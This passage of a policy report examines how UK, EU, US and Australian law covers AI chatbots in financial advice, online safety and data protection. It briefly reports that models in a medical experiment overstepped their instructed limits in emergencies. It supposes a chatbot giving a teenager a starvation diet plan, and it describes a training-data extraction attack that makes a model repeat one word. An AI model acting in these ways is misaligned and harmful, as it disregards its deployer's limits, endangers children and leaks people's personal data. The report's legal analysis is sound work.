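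| Bank's chatbot using the same model | The Consumer Duty; to name the fund, the bank needs permission to advise and must check that the fund suits her | The ombudsman; the FSCS if the bank has failed and the claim concerns regulated advice |
| Authorised adviser | The Consumer Duty; the adviser must ask about her finances, aims and experience, recommend only what is suitable, and explain why in writing | The ombudsman; the FSCS if the firm has failed |

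The bank is better protected against a claim if its chatbot stops after the general answer, but the customer keeps some of her rights. The ombudsman can consider a complaint about advice that a firm gives in connection with its regulated business, even when the advice isn't itself a regulated activity. The general chatbot's user can't complain to the ombudsman about either answer.

A cautious bank would instruct the model never to name a fund. It would have reason to test that instruction thoroughly, because the models in the medical experiment by Weissman and colleagues often overstepped their limits in emergencies. The bank might instead use targeted support, which the FCA has allowed since April 2026. This service lets an authorised firm with the right permission make suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of customers with common characteristics. But a language model tends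 to tailor its reply to the individual, so a bank that wants to stay within targeted support would have to restrict the model to suggestions designed for the whole group.

### The FCA's position on general chatbots

The FCA's March 2026 perimeter report included general-purpose models for the first time. The FCA wrote that people who use ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice" and have no ombudsman or FSCS protection. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the perimeter. The FCA placed the entry, one of 29 in the report, under "other issues outside our perimeter" rather than among the areas where it wants the law changed. It said its focus was making sure consumers understand what is regulated.

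The only reason the FCA gave for its conclusion was that general tools are not set up to help with financial advice or decisions. This reasoning is close to the intended purpose test for medical devices. It is hard to reconcile with the FCA's own guidance, whose test depends on what a customer could reasonably understand from a conversation. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny".

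A provider could argue that it isn't in the business of advising on investments, because it sells a general assistant and earns the same subscription whether people ask about funds or recipes. It could also point to its disclaimers as part of the context that an impartial observer would consider. An American provider might rely on an exclusion for overseas firms whose UK customers approach them unsolicited. These arguments are reasonable, but each depends on facts about the particular product, and they weaken if the provider advertises its chatbot as a money coach or connects it to people's bank accounts. The FCA's blanket statement therefore seems too confident, and a court would not have to follow it.

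Some regulated firms want the FCA to go further. Tisa, a trade body for the savings and investment industry, has asked the FCA and the Treasury to regulate AI search tools that people use for financial advice, and its policy executive called the current situation a "wild west" (Finextra's *Tisa calls on UK regulators to clamp down on AI search engines*). Tisa's members compete with those tools, but their complaint is fair because they must limit how personal their help is, while a chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter can discuss someone's entire finances.

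### The Mills Review

The FCA's board commissioned Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. He began in late 2025, received 140 written submissions, ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds, compared other countries' approaches and had Yonder Consulting run a survey. The review appeared on 6 July 2026, when Mills was about to leave the FCA. The board was free to reject his recommendations.

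Yonder surveyed 5,026 bank account holders online between 21 and 29 April, using quotas to match the population by age, income-related factors such as housing, and confidence with the internet. Of those who did at least one personal finance task, 16% used AI to help. Use was highest for reviewing investments (20%) and lower for bills and subscriptions (7%). One in five of those who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

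According to the review, 26% of people agreed that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people already using AI for financial services, 57% agreed.

Mills also reported that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them. The question was about a hypothetical product that would act on its own within goals the customer had set, not about trusting ChatGPT with their savings. Support was higher for AI that only assists (36%) or that asks permission before acting (30%). Survey answers about a hypothetical product are weak evidence of what people will do with their money.

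The finding on protection is more useful to the FCA because it shows what people misunderstand now. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if advice from a general-purpose tool went wrong. The rest believed that some protection existed or didn't know. An FCA survey in July found a similar problem among people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, though it covered only 666 people. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 44% of them wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, but *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives 40%.

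Mills placed uses of AI on a scale of five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool, and an observer watches while it acts within agreed limits. A consultant, despite the name, receives the AI's recommendations and makes the decision. Existing rules on advice work well for the first two roles. They work less well when a chatbot makes personal recommendations, which many already do, so the problem of what counts as regulated advice arises well before AI manages anyone's money unaided.

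The review made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure and adapt the perimeter, starting with a review of general-purpose models outside it.
2. Coordinate more closely with other authorities at home and abroad.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules on accountability and consumer protection.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which supports firms' experiments.
5. Lay the foundations for AI agents that handle money, including ways to verify an agent's identity and authority.
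6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, to spot problems that cross many firms.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service that helps people understand and manage money.

### Has the review of general-purpose models begun?

Mills wanted the FCA to examine how people use general-purpose tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm could result, and how the tools affect competition. Lawyers would study how the boundary between advice and guidance applies in a conversation, when a general tool carries on an activity "by way of business", and how the rules on promotions apply. The FCA would then choose between changing its guidance, asking the government to change the regulatory perimeter, and leaving both as they are. The proposal reopened a legal question that the FCA had answered in a few lines in March.

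The timetable is slightly ambiguous. One passage proposes conducting the review within three to six months of July, and another proposes finishing it in that period, which ends on 6 January 2027.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the FCA had started the review. In September it was still considering whether to hold one, according to *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026). On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into existing work. EconoTimes does not identify the one left out.

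In that speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. The FCA set no deadline and cannot compel a provider outside its perimeter to comply. A disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief that the FCA regulates chatbots, but it would not give users access to an ombudsman or improve a poor recommendation.

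Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). Only the Treasury and Parliament can change the regulatory perimeter, so new guidance or no change now looks more likely than extending it to general chatbots.

There is a reasonable case for regulatory restraint. Only about 9% of UK consumers take traditional financial advice, and a chatbot can explain a pension or compare savings accounts at almost no cost. If every provider needed authorisation, some would block questions about money, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose the most. Mills also found no technology company trying to make financial services its core business. But the FCA could accept this argument about what the rules should be and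 still clarify when recommending a named product counts as regulated advice under the current rules.

The Designated Activities Regime is an option between authorisation and no regulation. It lets the Treasury attach rules to a specific activity without making each business seek full authorisation. Such rules might require chatbots to explain the lack of protection before recommending an investment. Mills suggested that the FCA ask for direct powers under this regime and under consumer law.

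### Parliament's complaint about waiting

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. By the end of the year, the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm AI causes. It also called for stress tests based on AI failures.

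The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks. The FCA still holds that existing frameworks are enough and that it needs no extra AI rules, a position the law firm CMS recorded in *FCA: AI - our approach*. In June its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, accepted that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation, but Rathi (2026), *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, proposed more collaboration, competition and attention to system-wide risks. Mills had started work on the Mills Review before the committee reported, so the review was not a reply to the committee.

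In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in testing results for different groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. The examples give firms some of the practical help the committee requested, without adding requirements. The committee's criticism still applies to general chatbots, because the FCA has collected evidence of a widespread misunderstanding and has so far responded mainly by asking providers for disclaimers.

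### Reaching the provider through a bank

The FCA has much more power when a bank or insurer deploys a provider's model. The firm remains responsible for the service, whoever built the model. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas they run, and the FCA can act against them personally. Mills thinks the regime works well when people make the decisions, but expects managers to find it harder to show meaningful control over systems that act on their own.

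Outsourcing rules can also reach model providers through contracts. When a firm relies on a supplier for an important function, it must be able to monitor the supplier, obtain information from it and leave without serious disruption, and the contract must give regulators access too. The firm can pass these demands on to a model provider, although a small lender has little bargaining power against OpenAI or Google. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from a financial industry body, asked for clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers rules apply when a supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. Some TheCityUK members wanted worked examples, while others feared that examples would come to be treated as rules.

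The FCA has detected AI failings at more than 200 companies, and lawyers now expect supervision and enforcement, according to Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Grice reports that Rusu criticised tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or have exaggerated abilities. In November the FCA also told firms to be transparent with customers when they use AI agents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). This scrutiny changes how a bank uses a model, and may lead the bank to demand changes from its provider, but it doesn't help someone who uses ChatGPT directly.

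In the UK, regulators can deal with a supplier directly if the Treasury designates it a critical third party. The Treasury can do this if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, can then make rules for those services and demand information about them. The regime began in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and the Treasury Committee called on it to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

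The EU moved faster under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. That November, the European supervisory authorities designated 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but many banks buy language models through the cloud companies on it. An EU overseer can inspect a designated supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend the service.

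Both regimes deal with resilience, such as whether a bank could keep operating during an outage or a cyberattack. Designating OpenAI would let regulators ask what happens when its model fails at many firms at once, but it wouldn't make OpenAI responsible if the model recommended an unsuitable fund to a saver. Mills recognised this limit and proposed that the FCA consider asking for wider powers over critical third parties.

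### American and European regulators

The United States has a similar boundary for advice. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is someone paid to advise others on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Genuine publishers are exempt, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave impersonal advice. A chatbot's reply can be personal, so the exemption fits poorly. But a provider could argue that its users pay for a general assistant, not investment advice.

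The best-known AI cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concern what financial firms said about their technology. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed AI abilities it didn't have, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". These cases are easier to prove than one about bad advice, because the SEC can compare a firm's advertising with its software. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule against conflicts of interest in technology that firms use to guide investors. The rule could have covered a broker's chatbot, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

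In June 2024 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers, reminded its members that its ordinary rules apply when they use generative AI, including tools from other companies.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, American banking regulators can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Unlike British regulators, they don't have to wait for a finance ministry to designate the company first. In a 2023 report on banks' own chatbots, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a payment. The bureau did not penalise any bank in the report.

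In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers cases where staff use ChatGPT without the firm's approval. In March 2025 the authority warned consumers about relying on public AI tools to invest, much as the FCA has. The EU's AI Act adds requirements, now postponed to December 2027, for systems that score borrowers or price life and health insurance. A chatbot that recommends a share fund falls into neither category.

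## Which chatbots fall under online safety law

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has no category for chatbots; ministers introduced the bill in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The Act applies to particular kinds of internet service, so a chatbot's status depends largely on its technical features. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons briefing, describes the two main kinds. User-to-user services let people post material that others can see, as social networks, forums and dating apps do. Search services include Google and Bing. Since March 2025, both kinds have had to reduce the risk of illegal content. They must also protect children from harmful content if children are likely to use them. A third group, services that publish pornography, has had to check users' ages since July 2025.

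### Ofcom's three-part test

Ofcom (2026) set out its reading of the Act on 3 February. A chatbot is outside the Act altogether if it meets all three of these conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails any one of these conditions is in scope. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had already set out the same test in December, and much of the reasoning comes from Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Ofcom wrote that letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of a chatbot platform created chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

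On the first condition, the letter says that a chatbot is part of a user-to-user service if several people can talk to it in a group chat, or if users can create their own characters and offer them to others. The law firm Winston Taylor adds, in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), that other users only need to be able to come across the content, whether or not anyone does or its creator meant to share it.

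It is less clear which chatbots meet the search condition. Ofcom's letter gives, as an example of a search service, a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums. But a chatbot may get its results from another company's search engine, and Winston Taylor asks whether the chatbot's provider then controls the search function or is only a customer of it. Ofcom's discussion paper *The Era of Answer Engines* takes no view on whether any specific AI search tool is a regulated search service.

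In its letter, Ofcom describes the pornography duty as applying to images, video and audio, so writing erotic text doesn't seem to be enough on its own to bring a chatbot into scope.

None of the three conditions depends on how dangerous a chatbot is. They suit the problems Parliament had in mind, such as strangers' posts spreading through a network. A chatbot that repeatedly encourages a user to self-harm could meet all three and stay outside the Act.

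### Why a regulated service can give unregulated replies

Even when a chatbot is in scope, the Act may not cover everything it produces. The duties on illegal content and child safety apply to material that users share with each other and material that people encounter in or through search results. A reply that a model generates for one person without searching fits neither category, so only the rules on pornography are likely to apply to it.

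This matters most for social networks that run their own assistants. Winston Taylor points out that posts from an account the network controls are not user-generated content, whether software or an employee writes them. The network may have to mention the assistant in its risk assessment, but it is doubtful that the network has to do anything about the assistant's replies. If a user operates the bot, the Act treats the bot's posts as the user's own, even if the user hired the bot from another company.

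The definition for search services is wider. It covers content that the search engine presents in response to a request, not just copies of other people's pages, so it can include a summary that the model generates.

Regulators may also struggle to establish that a chatbot's reply is illegal. Many offences require a particular state of mind, such as an intention to encourage suicide, and a service's illegal-content duties apply only if it is reasonable to infer that all the elements of an offence are present. The Act allows for content from a bot to amount to an offence but doesn't specify whose intention counts. Winston Taylor thinks intent may be easier to infer when a bot follows fixed rules than when a language model produces replies that its provider couldn't predict. If nobody had the necessary intention, the reply may not be illegal content at all. The rules on content harmful to children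 avoid this difficulty because they are based on the effect on the child.

### Four products under the test

If a 15-year-old girl asks a chatbot how to live on 500 calories a day without her parents noticing, and it gives her a plan, it is encouraging an eating disorder. This is generally legal, but services covered by the Act's child safety duties must protect children from such material.

| Product | Is the service in scope? | Do the child safety duties cover this reply? |
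|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot with no search and no pornography | No | No |
| Chatbot with live web search | Probably, as a search service | Only if it searched to produce the reply |
| A social network's own assistant | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Probably not in a private chat; yes if she shares the reply with other users |
| Companion app that can make sexual images | Yes, at least for pornography | Only if the app is also a user-to-user service and another user made the character |

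With the second product, the girl could ask the same question twice and get one reply that the Act covers and one that it doesn't, because in many chatbots the model's output determines whether a search is run. A provider could reduce its duties by turning search off for health questions, although the replies might then be less accurate.

On the social network, the assistant's plan becomes user-generated content once the girl posts it in a group chat. Ofcom could then examine how the network protects other children from the plan, but the child who asked for it would already have received it.

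Winston Taylor thinks that the companion app Replika is not a user-to-user service, because each person talks to a private AI partner, but that Girlfriend GPT probably is, because its users can share characters. A companion app that makes sexual images must check ages under the Online Safety Act whether or not it is a user-to-user service, and this should also keep children away from any diet advice the app gives. If the company removed the images and kept everything else private, it could drop the age check, and the Act would no longer protect children from that advice.

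### The Novi investigation

The pornography rules have given Ofcom its clearest way to act against companion chatbots. On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, where people chat with AI characters (Ofcom, 2026). In late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. By then Ofcom had investigated 94 sites and apps under the Act.

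Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) lists two possible breaches. Novi may have failed to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography, and it may have failed to carry out and record an assessment of whether children were likely to use its site, Joi.com. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) gives the relevant provisions as sections 12 and 36. Section 12 belongs to the rules for user-to-user services, so Ofcom appears to be treating Joi.com as a place where users can encounter one another's content. It would be hard to bring the same charge against a companion app that keeps each user's content completely separate.

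Before Ofcom can find a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let Novi respond. The case was still open in June 2026, and no outcome was public by early December. A finding against Novi would settle only whether it kept children out, because Ofcom is not examining whether the characters manipulate adults or make them dependent.

An earlier case against an AI service had the same limit. Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 because Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, lacked effective age checks for visitors. The fine did not depend on any harm to the people in the photographs. The Act's limits also explain why Ofcom opened a case against the social network X over sexual images made with Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

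### The government's plan for standalone chatbots

Parliament has given ministers a way to close part of this gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received royal assent on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. Winston Taylor says ministers could place illegal content duties on AI providers, extend the duty to report child sexual abuse material, and give Ofcom more powers. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service.

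Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that the amendment would let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI content. They would do this through regulations, which Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend. This is quicker than passing another Act, but it leaves ministers to settle questions about privacy and speech that Parliament would usually scrutinise line by line.

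The government had to report on its progress by 31 December 2026. On 8 December it opened a consultation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The department acknowledges that chatbots posing similar risks can currently have different protections. The government is asking which services the new rules should cover and what those services should have to do. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

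Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and is asking how, not whether, to close the gap in the law. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service generating illegal material. The government's concerns include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorism, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. For the last of these, the regulations will need to address intent. Otherwise a provider could argue that a reply urging a user towards suicide wasn't illegal because nobody meant to encourage it.

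The proposals would still not cover the girl's diet plan if it came from a standalone chatbot, because the plan is harmful but legal. The same goes for most bad medical advice, flattery that feeds a delusion and design that encourages emotional dependence.

Another law passed at the same time might help protect children. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) describes a power to make providers of specified internet services restrict children's access to a service or feature, or limit their daily use of it. The power covers harm in general and isn't limited to user-to-user and search services, so ministers could apply it to companion chatbots. When the Act passed, ministers had not decided which services to restrict or at what ages.

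### ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU

The European Union has brought ChatGPT under stricter supervision by using an existing legal category. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates companies that carry, store or help people find information online. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

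ChatGPT faces EU risk rules under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because OpenAI reported 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people enter a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites, and returns results in any format, which can include a conversational reply. The definition fits less well when someone asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter or discuss a divorce, because the model may answer without searching anything.

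The designation nevertheless applies to ChatGPT, and the Commission describes the duties as covering risks from a company's "service and algorithmic systems". That wording seems broad enough to include replies written without a search. OpenAI could still argue that its duties as a search engine don't cover those replies, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

OpenAI had four months to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027. By then OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of its service, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The DSA also requires very large services to repeat the assessment at least once a year, pay for an independent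 audit, set up a compliance team and give approved researchers access to data.

OpenAI already had to manage some risks under the EU's AI Act. Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface told AFP that the DSA could widen those duties. The DSA's list of risks is much closer to the everyday problems of chatbots than the British proposals are, because it includes harms to well-being and to children even when no one has broken the law.

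### Assessing risks and removing content

Online safety laws developed around removing content. Someone reports a post, the company decides whether it breaks the law or the site's rules, and a moderator deletes it before more people see it. This works poorly for a private chatbot. Deleting a dangerous reply from a user's history protects almost nobody, because that user has usually read it by the time anyone reports it, and the next person to ask may get a different reply.

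A duty to assess systemic risks applies to the product as a whole. For the girl's question, OpenAI would have to consider how often ChatGPT gives such plans to people who appear to be children, whether its safeguards weaken during long conversations, and whether its memory of earlier chats makes the problem worse. It could then retrain the model, add a filter or strengthen its age checks, and measure whether the rate fell. The UK's Act contains both kinds of duty, but the duty to assess risks is likely to matter more for chatbot replies.

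A risk duty is harder to enforce. One terrible reply doesn't prove a breach, because the law requires reasonable and effective measures, not a perfect product. The Commission has to show that the company overlooked a risk or did too little about it, and most of the evidence comes from the company itself. Audits and access for researchers help, although auditors have little experience with language models. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. It was for transparency and other violations that are easier to prove than a badly managed risk.

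The DSA's threshold of 45 million users leaves another gap. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, but a companion app with two million lonely users would fall far below the threshold, however risky it was. If the app also did no searching and hosted no public content, it is doubtful that even the DSA's lighter rules would apply to it.

### Australia's codes for companion chatbots

Australia's online safety rules explicitly cover companion chatbots. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes of practice, which become binding if the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, finds that they protect the public adequately and registers them. In September 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes on material unsuitable for children. These codes cover AI companions and took effect on 9 March 2026. Inman Grant had heard reports of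 children as young as ten spending hours a day with such chatbots, sometimes in sexual conversations.

The codes require companies to stop chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with children, or conversations that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies must check users' ages where the risk is high. The penalty for a breach is up to A$49.5 million. In Australia, the diet plan could therefore put a companion app in breach even if the girl was the only user in the conversation and the app had not run a search and could not generate images.

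In October 2025, before these codes applied, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI), requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. A company that ignores such a notice risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. The notices were orders for information, not findings of a breach, but Ofcom could not be sure of having the same power over a private companion app in Britain, because it would first have to establish that the app was in scope.

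Australia's codes on unsuitable material protect children, so they do little for an adult whose chatbot encourages self-harm or dependence. They also rely on age checks, which some teenagers will get around, and adults must prove their age before having private conversations.

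## What data protection authorities require of chatbots

Data protection authorities have much less trouble showing that their law covers a chatbot. The GDPR applies whenever a company collects, stores or otherwise uses personal data (any information about an identifiable person), and it makes no general exception for public information. UK law has largely the same rules. But legislators wrote these rules with databases in mind, where a company can look up one person's record and change or delete it. A language model has no such records, because training turns its training text into billions of numbers that together determine which words the model produces.

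Suppose a nurse called Anna wrote about her depression on a public forum in 2014, using her real name. A provider copies the forum and trains a model on it. Years later Anna asks the provider's chatbot for advice about her marriage, and the provider keeps the conversation to train its next model. Then a patient asks the chatbot who Anna is, and it falsely replies that she lost her licence for stealing drugs.

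| Where personal data enter | Legal question | Authorities' answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Text scraped from the web | Can a company train on it without asking the people it concerns? | Often yes, if the company passes the legitimate interests test and works to keep special category data out |
| Users' conversations | Can a company reuse them for training? | In a Belgian case, yes for ordinary conversations, but only with explicit consent for special category data |
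| Answers about real people | Must they be accurate, and can the person have them corrected or erased? | The duty of accuracy applies, but it is unsettled what a provider must do to meet it |

The provider needs a legal basis for each use of Anna's data. It could ask for her consent or rely on legitimate interests, which allow a company to use personal data without consent if its need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Information about her depression is special category data, so the provider would also need one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent.

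### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information. If a trained model retained no trace of a person's data, the provider could run it without any GDPR obligations to that person, although the provider would still have needed a legal basis for the training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data because it contains only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them.

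The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities agree common positions, declined to adopt a general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority requested, explains that a model's parameters can "absorb" information about people and that someone may be able to extract it. The EDPB therefore treats a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and very unlikely that the model would reveal such data in reply to a question, whether or not the questioner was looking for it.

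When deciding whether a model is anonymous, an authority has to consider every method of identifying people from the model that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the method's cost, the time it takes and how the technology is developing. A model that only a company's employees can use may qualify as anonymous more easily than one open to the public. The company must also document its case for anonymity, because an assertion isn't enough.

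This test will be hard for public chatbots to pass. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose 2023 research the EDPB cites, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually began reproducing passages from its training data instead, some of which contained people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Providers have since tried to block such attacks, but the experiment shows why an authority can't judge a model only by its normal behaviour.

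The European Data Protection Board says a model is never anonymous if its developer designed it to use personal data from its training to answer questions about particular people. A chatbot that can recount a politician's career without searching the web seems to come close to that description.

The position of deployers became more complicated in September 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports that the EDPB adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 that take the ruling into account. A hospital using a model to summarise letters might now argue that it has no realistic way to find Anna in the model,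 but that argument would be weak if its staff could type in her name.

### The three-step test for legitimate interests

Providers generally rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground for training. According to Chiara (2025), OpenAI named this ground in its response to the Italian authority and also let users opt out of having their conversations used. The EDPB accepts that a company can rely on this ground if it passes a three-step test.

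The company starts by identifying its interest, which must be lawful, clearly described and real. Most chatbot companies should meet this requirement, because the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest.

The provider must then show that it needs the personal data. An authority will ask whether training on the data would serve the provider's purpose, and whether the provider could achieve that purpose less intrusively. A provider can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model needs a huge variety of text, but would find it harder to explain why the model needs telephone numbers or bank details.

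The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The outcome depends on how private the information is, how the company obtained it, what could happen to people as a result and whether they could reasonably have expected this use. If people's interests and rights outweigh the company's interest, the company can add safeguards beyond its legal duties. For example, it could let anyone object before training without giving a reason, or delete data even when the law doesn't require it.

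The test is flexible enough to suit both a small research model and ChatGPT, but that flexibility makes the outcome hard to predict. The company carries out the assessment itself, and an authority may not examine it until years after training. The opinion also did not address special category data, although any large collection of web pages is bound to contain some.

### Scraping the web

The EDPB addressed that problem, among others, in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026. Web scraping means using software to copy large numbers of web pages. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work as a legal basis, since a company has no relationship with the people whose posts it copies. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but the absence of such a file doesn't mean the site's users have consented.

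The website's rules still matter when a company weighs people's expectations. In one of the EDPB's examples, a person posts on an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and warns users that it may happen, so the person can reasonably expect companies to train on the post. In another, the platform blocks scraping and tells users that it doesn't allow AI training on their data, so users can't be expected to foresee that training.

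Anna's post fits neither example well. The EDPB accepts that people may now know that others reuse what they publish, but it doesn't accept that they expect reuse for every purpose and every kind of information. Anna wrote her post eight years before ChatGPT appeared. Relying on a platform's notices also leaves much of her protection to the platform's owner, who might want to sell users' posts for training.

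Under the draft, companies should decide what data they need before collecting it, and leave out sites used mainly by children and sites that clearly object to scraping. They should also filter out details with a recognisable format, such as social security numbers. As a further safeguard, they can avoid pages that require a login.

A company doesn't always have to contact the people whose data it collects. If it scrapes twenty years of forum posts by thousands or millions of people it can't readily reach, it can publish a notice instead. But if it collects recent discussions among 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it has, it must notify each of them.

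The EDPB also describes a text model that should generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible sources where people have clearly made the content public, respects copyright, names its sources, limits how much the model memorises and helps people exercise their rights. By contrast, a company that gathers voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the recordings or limiting misuse, can't rely on legitimate interests. Most large models probably fall between these examples.

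### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Special category data, such as health information, pose a more basic problem. The GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies, but a company that copies a forum might not discover until afterwards that a post reveals someone's depression. On a strict reading, the company would already have broken the law by copying the post.

The EDPB draws on a 2019 judgment about search engines, *GC and Others*. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine doesn't have to check every page in advance, but it must consider removing a link when someone complains. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can help an AI developer if its scraping resembles the work of a search engine, it collects sensitive data only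 incidentally, it can't readily tell how much it has collected, and it takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

Measures to protect sensitive data continue throughout the life of the model. The developer should filter sources beforehand, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and block replies that reveal them. If sensitive data still appear, the developer must strengthen the filters and, in the longer term, consider "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it no longer holds particular information.

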